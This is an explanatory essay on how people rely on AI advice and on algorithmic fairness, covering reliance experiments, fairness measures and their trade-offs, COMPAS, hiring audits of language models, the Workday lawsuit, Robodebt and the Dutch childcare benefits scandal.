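Schemmer and colleagues tested this by asking 199 people recruited online to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. The system was normally 86 percent accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong about half of them. One group saw only the system's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it.

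| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice when wrong at first (RAIR) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Resisted wrong advice when right at first (RSR) | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Average trust, on a seven-point scale | 4.45 | 4.40 |

With the highlighting, people made better use of correct advice, although this result only just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05). They also resisted wrong advice slightly less, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that the highlighting may have taught people something about fake reviews, so that they were learning from the system more than judging it. But the task was so hard that people working alone were right only about 55 percent of the time, and advice did not make either group significantly more accurate. People who have this much trouble recognizing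 a fake review would probably also struggle to notice a bad explanation.

Schemmer and colleagues list five earlier experiments that tested the highlighting of influential features. Highlighting improved reliance in two, worsened it in two and made no difference in one.

The type of explanation matters too. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares feature-based explanations, which point to the parts of a case that influenced the system, with example-based ones, which show other cases for comparison. People who saw examples switched to right advice more often than people who saw only features, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation. The size of both effects is very uncertain. The gain in switching to right advice could be anything from 0.3 to 32.9 percent, and the loss in resisting wrong advice could be from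 1.0 to 24.6 percent.

Explanations written in ordinary prose may be especially persuasive. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long written explanations if they sound plausible, without checking closely whether they are accurate or consistent. The paper proposes showing explanations that support the AI's advice only when a user's trust is low, because users are most likely to ignore good advice then.

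In another recent experiment, explanations helped overall but did not help people spot errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations also did not measurably change how well people told right advice from wrong. The gain may therefore have come from people accepting more advice in general. Accepting more advice helps while the system is mostly right, but it can do harm in cases the system handles badly.

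Explanations can also make people less willing to accept advice. In a 2024 experiment by Schoeffer and others, people overrode more recommendations when the explanations highlighted features related to gender, and fewer when they highlighted only features relevant to the task. Neither kind of explanation made people better at choosing which recommendations to override. People seem to have treated the explanation as a sign of whether the system was respectable rather than whether the particular recommendation was correct.

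### Confidence displays and forced reflection

A system can also display its confidence in each result. If it shows 95 percent for one ranking and 55 percent for the next, the medic knows which one to check. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), by Lu, Wang and Yin, cites research suggesting that such a simple display may help people judge when to rely on a system. This only works if the software's confidence is lower when its ranking is likely to be wrong. Showing 95 percent beside a bad ranking could make over-reliance worse.

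Evidence is mixed on whether conveying a system's confidence helps people rely on it appropriately. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations improved reliance when the system adapted them to its confidence, but ordinary highlighting made reliance worse. Raees and Papangelis, however, list showing a system's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect.

Other designers try to make people think before they accept advice, which researchers call cognitive forcing. A system may, for instance, withhold its recommendation until the user has given her own answer. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance. But people may then stick to their own answer and give good advice too little weight. Schemmer and colleagues suspect this happened in their experiment, where people who started with a wrong answer followed correct advice less than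 40 percent of the time.

Researchers can calculate the two ratios only by asking people for an answer before they see the advice, which may itself discourage over-reliance. A medic who sees the software's ranking before she has formed a view may accept more wrong advice than researchers would expect from a laboratory study of the same software.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance directly. By their count, interventions had a positive influence in seven studies, a negative influence in five and no explicit effect in six. The helpful measures included cognitive forcing, second opinions and explanations that set out deductive reasoning. Feature-based and example-based explanations were among those with no effect. Some of the negative influences were circumstances, such as a difficult task, that nobody would introduce as a remedy, so the count doesn't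 show that five attempts to help people backfired.

These experiments may also be a poor guide to how professionals behave. Twenty of the 22 relied on novices, most of them paid online workers, and seven used a simulated AI system. Raees and Papangelis describe people as weighing the effort of checking advice against what they stand to lose. Someone will check a message to her boss for an unprofessional tone more carefully than she will check an AI system's classification of a tweet's mood. A medic has far more at stake than the participants in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, who earned a 12-cent bonus for each review they judged correctly. She may therefore check the software's advice more carefully, but with forty casualties waiting, she may not have time to give her own answer first.

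### When reported trust and reliance move apart

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than measuring how they use its advice, but their answers can be misleading. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting changed how people used correct advice but barely changed their average trust, so a company that only asked its users about trust would have missed the effect.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares how much people said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. People who reported more reliance tended to follow the system more often (a correlation of 0.425), but their answers accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. People who used the system's explanations tended to report more reliance, while those who went back to the underlying evidence tended to report less.

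Schoeffer and colleagues point out that how people use advice depends not only on trust but also on time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence. Raees and Papangelis add that people may trust a system a great deal simply because it agrees with them, which doesn't show that they can recognise its mistakes.

These findings matter for moral decisions, where people cannot easily check advice against an outcome. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that even inconsistent AI advice can influence moral judgments, and evidence that people may examine an AI system's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. If the triage software ranks the medic's comrade first, as she hoped, she may never check how it estimated the allied soldier's chances.

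## What counts as a fair outcome, and how AI systems measure up

The reliance ratios measure a user's mistakes but not whom they harm. A medic and her software could together make very few mistakes, yet make nearly all of them on allied soldiers. Outcome fairness concerns how benefits, burdens and errors are distributed among people and groups, not whether people perceive a decision as fair. Researchers have proposed many measures of outcome fairness, and a system that does well on one often has to do badly on another.

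### Four measures of fairness

Suppose an employer uses software to shortlist applicants for bookkeeping jobs. A hundred people apply from the east side of a city and a hundred from the west side. Half of the eastern applicants could do the job, but only a fifth of the western ones. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Able and shortlisted | 40 | 16 |
| Able but rejected | 10 | 4 |
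| Unable but shortlisted | 10 | 4 |
| Unable and rejected | 40 | 76 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

**Equal selection rates** means the software shortlists the same share of each group. Here it shortlists 50 percent of the eastern applicants and 20 percent of the western ones, so it fails. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes this measure as well suited to hiring and university admissions, where the law may require similar proportions from different groups. But the measure doesn't account for ability. If the employer shortlisted 35 people from each side, at least 15 of the western ones would be unable to do the job, and at least 15 able eastern applicants would miss out.

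**Equal error rates** means that the software makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. The software meets only half of this standard. The false negative rate, the share of able applicants it rejects, is 20 percent in both the east (10 of 50) and the west (4 of 20). The false positive rate, the share of unable applicants it shortlists, is 20 percent in the east (10 of 50) but 5 percent in the west (4 of 80), so an unable applicant from the east is four times as likely to get an interview as one from the west.

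**Equal predictive value** means that being shortlisted is equally good evidence of ability in both groups. The software meets this standard because 80 percent of the people it shortlists from each group can do the job.

**Similar treatment of similar people** compares individuals rather than groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed measuring how alike two people are for the task at hand and requiring the system to treat similar people similarly. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) applies this to a sample of job applicants, using differences such as years of experience to calculate the distance between two people. Their results must not differ by more than that distance. If two bookkeepers are 0.1 apart, scores of 0.8 and 0.5 would be unfair to the second.

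The hard part is deciding what makes people similar. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether five years of keeping a family shop's accounts count as much as five years in an office. Swapping two casualties' unit badges avoids this difficulty because the men's injuries don't change, so anyone who thinks badges shouldn't matter would treat each man as the same case before and after the swap.

### Why the measures conflict

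The bookkeeping software has different false positive rates for the two groups because the other numbers in the example leave it no choice. Chouldechova derives the connection in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that has the trait the software is trying to predict. Here the trait is being able to do the job.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of selected people who have the trait.
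- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the trait whom the software misses.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people without the trait whom the software selects.

The eastern applicants show where the equation comes from. Half of them are able (p = 0.5), and the software shortlists 80 percent of those (1 − FNR = 0.8), so able people on the shortlist make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of all eastern applicants. Since 80 percent of the people on the shortlist are able (PPV = 0.8), the ratio of unable to able people on it is (1 − PPV)/PPV = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Unable people on the shortlist therefore make up 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 of all eastern applicants. Dividing this by the share of eastern applicants who are unable (1 − p = 0.5) gives a false positive rate of 0.2.

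For the western applicants, only the base rate p changes. It is 20 percent, so p/(1 − p) falls from 1 to 0.25, and the false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05.

The employer could make the false positive rates equal only by giving up something else. She could lower the eastern rate to 5 percent and keep the predictive value at 80 percent, but the software would then have to reject 80 percent of the able eastern applicants. Or she could raise the western rate to 20 percent, but the western shortlist would then contain 16 able people and 16 unable ones. Anyone who noticed would have reason to take a western applicant's shortlisting less seriously.

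Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching theorem for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 70 percent, 70 percent have the trait, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the trait receive the same average score in both groups.
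- Balance for the negative class: people who lack the trait receive the same average score in both groups.

A system can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. Suppose that in both groups people with the trait score x on average and people without it score y. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). If p differs between the groups while x and y do not, the equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which means every score is exactly right.

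Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the theorem applies no matter how someone arrives at the scores. A panel of experienced recruiters therefore faces the same conflict as the software.

### COMPAS, and two sides that were both right

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused a risk-assessment program called COMPAS of bias against black defendants. Courts across the United States were using such programs in decisions such as whether to release someone before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

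| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS rated higher risk (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders whom COMPAS rated low risk (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk score was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were true. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the judge's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

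Chouldechova's equation shows how much the base rates contribute to the gap in false positive rates. If COMPAS had worked exactly as well for white defendants as for black ones, with a predictive value of 63 percent and a false negative rate of 28 percent, the white false positive rate would still have been only 27 percent, against 45 percent for black defendants. Northpointe was therefore right that much of the gap follows from the difference in reoffending, but this does little to help defendants wrongly labelled a risk.

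*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also identifies a mistake in how ProPublica's reporters processed their data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. The mistake distorted the predictive values but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main complaint still holds.

Neither side's measure shows whether COMPAS was good enough to use, because a program can make mistakes equally often about every group and still make too many. Around four in ten of the defendants it rated higher risk did not reoffend. Danielle Citron, a law professor whom ProPublica interviewed, was astonished that anyone would accept so many errors in a system meant to prevent false accusations.

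### Choosing a measure by the harm

If no system can satisfy every measure of fairness, one response is to ask which mistakes do the most harm. Chouldechova imagines a rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and low-risk defendants the minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average penalty then differs between groups by the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If a higher-risk score meant 30 days in jail and a low score meant none, ProPublica's figures imply that black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend about six days longer in jail on average than their white counterparts.

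The same scores could do good if officials used them to decide who gets help. Some risk programs exist to identify people who need more support to stay out of prison. A false positive might then cost the public some money, while a false negative would deprive someone of support. If COMPAS were used this way, white defendants would have more reason to complain, because it rated many white reoffenders low risk.

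The harm from a wrong lending decision is not always obvious. Approving a borrower who can't repay is a false positive in her favour, but she may lose her house. The bank and the borrower also stand to lose different things, and a measure that protects one may neglect the other.

Some researchers think the theorems make the conflict look worse than it is. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that the theorems mainly show a conflict between flawed criteria, rather than a basic limit on fair machine learning. The bookkeeping example gives this view some support, because the false positive rates differ there even though a place on the shortlist means the same for everyone. A defender of equal error rates can answer that someone harshly penalized by mistake has no reason to care how accurate the label was for other people.

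Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, reply that perfect equality is unnecessary in practice. They show that many models can satisfy several of the criteria at once if small differences are allowed. For instance, 50 percent of one group and 45 percent of another might be able to do a job. If the software has a predictive value of 80 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent for both groups, its false positive rates are 20 and 16.4 percent. An employer who tolerates differences of up to five percentage points could accept that. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Allowing small differences therefore works best when the groups are already similar, and it would not have helped much with COMPAS.

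Another way to satisfy conflicting fairness measures is to move the inequality elsewhere. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who change their behaviour in response to how a system will classify them. In that setting, a system can achieve both equal error rates and equal predictive value, but only by attaching different rewards or penalties to the same classification in different groups. For example, a bank might have to charge approved borrowers from one neighbourhood more interest than approved borrowers from another, which the borrowers paying more would probably consider unfair.

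*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) presents a proof that no finite checklist of fairness criteria, however long, can certify an algorithm as fair. Such checks can still expose a particular unfairness, as ProPublica's did.

### Questioning the base rates

The theorems take the difference in reoffending between groups as given. ProPublica could observe only whether people faced new charges, not whether they committed new crimes. If the police catch black offenders more often than white offenders who do the same things, the records exaggerate the difference in reoffending. They also make COMPAS look more accurate for black defendants than it is, because its predictions of reoffending count as correct when black defendants are arrested for behaviour that would not have led to a white person's arrest.

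*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) separates the trait a decision-maker cares about from what the data record. A decision-maker may assume that the data show the trait accurately, or that the groups are equal and any recorded difference comes from structural bias. Suppose 50 of the western bookkeepers can do the job, the same number as in the eastern group, but only 20 have a certificate because the colleges on the west side don't offer the course. If the employer treats the certificate as ability, the software may reject 30 able people without anyone counting those rejections as mistakes.

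The same data usually cannot show which assumption is right. The employer could find out more by giving some applicants without certificates a trial week. A court cannot experiment as freely with people's liberty, but it could compare arrest records with victim surveys or look at crimes that the police are equally likely to detect in both groups.

A difference may also be real and still be unjust. If children on the west side had worse schools, the western applicants may know less bookkeeping. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues that algorithmic justice requires moving from formal fairness, which compares a system's outputs with mathematical definitions, to substantive fairness. An employer who took this advice might pay for training on the west side instead of adjusting the shortlist. That could do more good than any change to the software, though it would come too late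 for current applicants.

### A badly chosen target

Accurate data can also measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helped a large US hospital choose patients for a programme of extra care. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

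That assumption holds on average, but it fails when equally sick people receive different amounts of care. Two patients might have equally severe diabetes and equally weak hearts, but one sees a specialist every month, while the other lives far from the clinic, can't get time off work and goes only when she is desperate. The algorithm would correctly predict higher costs for the first patient and rank that patient higher.

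In the hospital's data, Black patients cost less than white patients who were equally ill. The algorithm did not use race and predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictive value would not have revealed a problem. But among patients with scores just high enough for automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that giving equally sick patients the same chance of a place would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

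Unlike in the COMPAS case, fixing the bias here did not require choosing between measures of fairness. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84 percent. They could discover the problem only because they had the patients' medical records as well as their bills. A hospital that checked the algorithm against costs alone would still have thought it worked.

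### Audits of language models

Another response to the conflict between measures is to compare a system with the people it would replace, since an unfair program might still be an improvement if those people are more unfair. Economists have measured human bias in hiring by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with distinctively white names 50 percent more often than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters found a gap of 1.6 points after sending about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies.

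Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 14 language models in place of employers. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, one applicant at a time, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test of gender on 13 of the models. The table shows four of the models.

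| Model | Race gap, in percentage points | Gender gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white applicants | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black applicants | 2.12 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | None detected | None detected |

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, was the only model that clearly favoured white applicants, and its bias was larger than the one Kline and colleagues found among employers. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black applicants, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Two more favoured Black applicants by about 0.4 points, but those results are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no detectable gap.

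Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training pushed models away from the patterns in their original data. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, and only one of the models dates from 2023. The bias also varied between models from the same company. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black applicants by 3.01 points, while its larger Llama-3.3-70B showed no clear racial gap, so an employer would have to test the exact model it uses. Gao and colleagues do not regard the reversal as progress towards fairness, because a model that favours Black applicants still treats similar people differently.

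*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models on hiring, lending and emergency triage. The study used 12 profiles in each field, such as a credit file or a description of a patient's symptoms, and gave each profile 40 different names that signalled race and gender. The models rated people from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked people in groups of four. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', and the gap in shortlisting rates was 0.2 percentage points.

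This null result is stronger for some tasks than for others. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether models treat minority applicants worse when ranking people side by side, as Lukk had reported earlier in 2026 for charitable aid. They could rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk found for job applicants, but not for borrowers or patients, because those rankings were less precise. The medic's software ranks casualties side by side, which is the kind of task for which the study offers the least reassurance.

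Candidates listed first in the prompt gained 0.11 places on average, which was as large as any effect of race or gender in the study. A hospital could easily correct for this by shuffling the list and asking the model several times.

The two audits don't fully agree. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black applicants by 1.04 points, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear difference across five models that included it. This may be partly because Vohra and Ravikiran combined the results, which could hide a bias in one model. Gao and colleagues also used many more profiles, so they could detect smaller gaps. A single applicant would hardly notice a one-point gap, but if 100,000 people from each group applied, one group would get 1,000 more interviews.

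Earlier audits conflict more sharply. Vohra and Ravikiran cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found language models favouring women and minorities, and others from 2024 that found them penalising minority applicants. All of these studies had the models judge one application at a time, but they used different models, names, résumés and scales, so nobody can tell which difference produced the conflict. Neither of the 2026 audits found clear evidence that recent models prefer white names. That is encouraging, but a preference for white names is only one narrow kind of unfairness.

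Audits that swap names test whether a model treats similar people similarly. They do not measure error rates, because nobody knows which of the invented applicants would have done the job well. They also miss any bias that works through the rest of the application. A model that rejects everyone with a two-year résumé gap would pass, because both applicants in a pair have the same gap. But it would exclude many people who have been seriously ill. Something similar can happen in lending. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fuster and others in which machine learning made credit predictions more accurate but widened disparities between racial groups, because some groups gained more than others from the better predictions.

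### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California is about this kind of indirect effect. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), he says that companies using its screening tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. The case concerns three features of the software. One compares the skills on a résumé with those in the job advertisement, another grades how well an application fits the job, and the third searches a company's past applicants for people to suggest. Neither group of researchers that audited language models tested these tools, so the audits are not evidence about them.

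Mobley and the applicants who have joined him rely on a legal theory called disparate impact. They are trying to show that Workday's tools produce significantly worse results for people of a particular race, sex or age, or for people with disabilities, which is close to a complaint about unequal selection rates. They don't necessarily have to prove that Workday meant to discriminate, as lawyers at Duane Morris explain in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

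Workday denies the allegations. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* said that the software considers only job qualifications, not race, age or disability, and that employers make the hiring decisions themselves. Even if the first claim is true, it does not answer a complaint about disparate impact, because a program can ignore disability and still penalise something that often goes with it. The applicants give gaps in employment as an example, and Judge Rita Lin refused to drop that part of the case. The second claim is more convincing if recruiters also study the applications that the software ranks low, because otherwise they leave much of the decision to the software.

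In 2024 Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the rest of the case continue. In May 2025 she allowed lawyers to notify other applicants who might have suffered age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people have since joined that part of the case. In June 2026 she let most of the claims under California law go ahead. Workday's request for an immediate appeal on the age claims failed in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

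Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, supported Mobley early in the case. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact in its own enforcement. Private applicants can still sue on that basis, as Mobley's case shows.

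No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to certify a class action that could cover millions of people. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age group of 15,000, arguing that each employer sets up and uses the software differently. Lin plans to hear arguments on the class action in March 2027 and, by mid-November, had not ruled on the age group. If she breaks it up, its members could still sue individually, but an applicant who sees only her own rejections cannot tell whether the software selects older people less often. According to Hoff's *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026), the applicants' lawyers also argue that the cost and complexity of the case make individual lawsuits unrealistic.

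## Reasons, appeal and responsibility as parts of fair treatment

When screening software rejects a job applicant within hours and gives no reason, she may object to more than the result. Even if the software makes equally few mistakes about every group, she cannot find out why it rejected her, correct an error in her file or get anyone to look again. Her complaint is about procedural fairness, which is fairness in how someone reaches a decision. It has six parts:

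- Consistency: the same rules apply to everyone.
- Relevant grounds: only facts that bear on the question affect the result.
- Reasons: the decision subject learns why the decision went as it did, in terms she can understand.
- A hearing: she can give her side and correct the facts.
- Appeal: someone with the power to change the decision will look at it again.
- Responsibility: an identifiable person answers for the result.

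How fully a decision-maker can give reasons, hear appeals and answer for the outcome depends on the circumstances. A medic with forty casualties cannot hear each patient's case before she ranks them, but the army can publish its triage rules in advance and a board can review her choices afterwards. An office that decides about jobs or benefits rarely has so little time.

### Why a correct decision can still wrong someone

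Suppose a council's software stops Ana's housing benefit because it treats her foreign surname as a sign of hidden income. Ana happens to earn slightly more than the limit, so she is not entitled to the benefit, and a test of accuracy would count the decision as correct. But the software would also have stopped the benefit of a neighbour with the same surname and no income. The council has judged Ana by her surname, which has nothing to do with her earnings.

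The duty to give reasons is harder to reduce to accuracy than the objection to bad grounds. A sceptic could say that bad grounds matter only when they lead to mistakes about other people. But suppose the council replaces the software with a program that reads payslips and never makes a mistake, and Ana gets a letter that says only "Your benefit has ended." She does not know whether she is 5 euros over the limit or 500, so she cannot decide whether to work one shift fewer. She also has no way of knowing that the program is never wrong. Perfect software might make a hearing unnecessary, but the council would still owe her an explanation.

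### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, describes how the Department of Human Services looked for overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the department often had only a yearly figure from the tax office. It therefore relied heavily on income averaging, which treated the year's earnings as equal fortnightly amounts.

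An example with invented figures shows how averaging a person's income over a year could produce a false debt. Suppose a student's benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 in that fortnight. For 13 fortnights she studies, earns nothing and correctly receives A$6,500. For the other 13 she works full time for A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Someone with that income would be entitled to only A$100 a fortnight, so the calculation produces a debt of 13 × A$400 = A$5,200, even though she owes nothing.

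Peter Whiteford, who analysed income averaging for the official inquiry, explains in The Conversation that the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people who do not work standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. The method was therefore least reliable for many of the people most likely to need benefits. It did not require advanced AI, since anyone could do the calculation on paper.

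Robodebt was consistent in that it applied the same formula to everyone, but its notices gave people little basis for a challenge. According to *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens, a political party, the government sent 20,000 notices a week at the scheme's peak in 2017 without explaining how it had calculated the debts. To disprove her debt, the student might have needed payslips from years earlier that she had no reason to keep.

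People could appeal, and many won. Yet Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt while the department kept using the formula on everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official inquiry, recommended that the responsible departments bring important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials, and that significant first-instance rulings on social security be published, which would help other people with the same complaint.

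By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government kept it until November 2019. According to The New Daily (2023), the inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

Estimates of the harm from Robodebt differ partly because some count the debts the government claimed and others the money it collected. Mortgage Business reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government settled with its victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020. Mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister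 Albanese quotes the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch scandal, the tax authority used a risk classification model to help decide whom to investigate. The model scored applications for childcare benefits by their risk of inaccuracy, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Civil servants then did additional checks on the parents it selected.

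One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that applicants without it received higher risk scores. An article in the AI Incident Database says the authority also treated dual nationality and low income as signs of risk. Yet nationality has no bearing on whether a parent reports childcare hours correctly. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes the model as a self-learning algorithm, so it was more sophisticated than Robodebt's formula. Still, officials had developed the criteria themselves and could have scored applications against a list of risk factors without AI.

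The model did not cause all of the harm. Politico reports that the tax authority ordered Chermaine Leysner in 2012 to repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008. The authority launched the model only in 2013, so the model cannot have started her case. Officials also chose to penalise families on a mere suspicion of fraud. A more accurate model would have sent them fewer innocent parents, but the process would still have been unfair.

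Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, most of them from low-income families. The scandal brought down the government. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the authority was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks and similar action.

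Unequal selection can be unfair even if every check reaches the right answer. Suppose there are 1,000 parents of Dutch descent and 1,000 of foreign descent, and 50 in each group have made a mistake on their forms. Officials randomly check 100 parents from the first group and 200 from the second. On average they will find 5 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second. Each finding is correct, but about 190 parents of foreign descent will have been investigated despite making no mistake, compared with about 95 of Dutch descent. Like skewed arrest records, the results would also make the second group look twice as prone to mistakes.

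A formal report to the Dutch parliament in 2024 warned that the childcare benefit failings could happen again unless officials fundamentally changed how they regard people's constitutional rights (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). In May 2026, a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling*, 2026).

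### Whether people can recognise an unfair system

People who think a system's procedure is fair also tend to think the system is trustworthy. Among the 58 participants in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), the two ratings had a correlation of 0.78. But each participant gave both ratings, so a general liking for the system could have raised both.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether such impressions reliably indicate fair outcomes. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same AI recommendations, six of which were wrong. The AI mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

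One group saw only the recommendations. A second also saw highlights on words relevant to the task, such as "research", and a third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as pronouns. In both cases the model had actually used the highlighted words, because the researchers had built two models that relied on different words but made the same recommendations for these biographies.

| | No highlighting | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
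|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gap between the shares of women and men professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Wider than without highlighting | 9.7 points |

The people who saw gendered words thought the system was less fair, but they treated women and men more equally in their own decisions. They overruled the AI more often when it called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one, and they also mislabeled more male professors as teachers, so the greater equality did not come from spotting the AI's mistakes. The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

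Across the two groups that saw highlighting, people who rated the system least fair overrode 52 percent of its recommendations, while those who rated it most fair overrode 31 percent. The people who overrode more were no better at choosing which recommendations to override.

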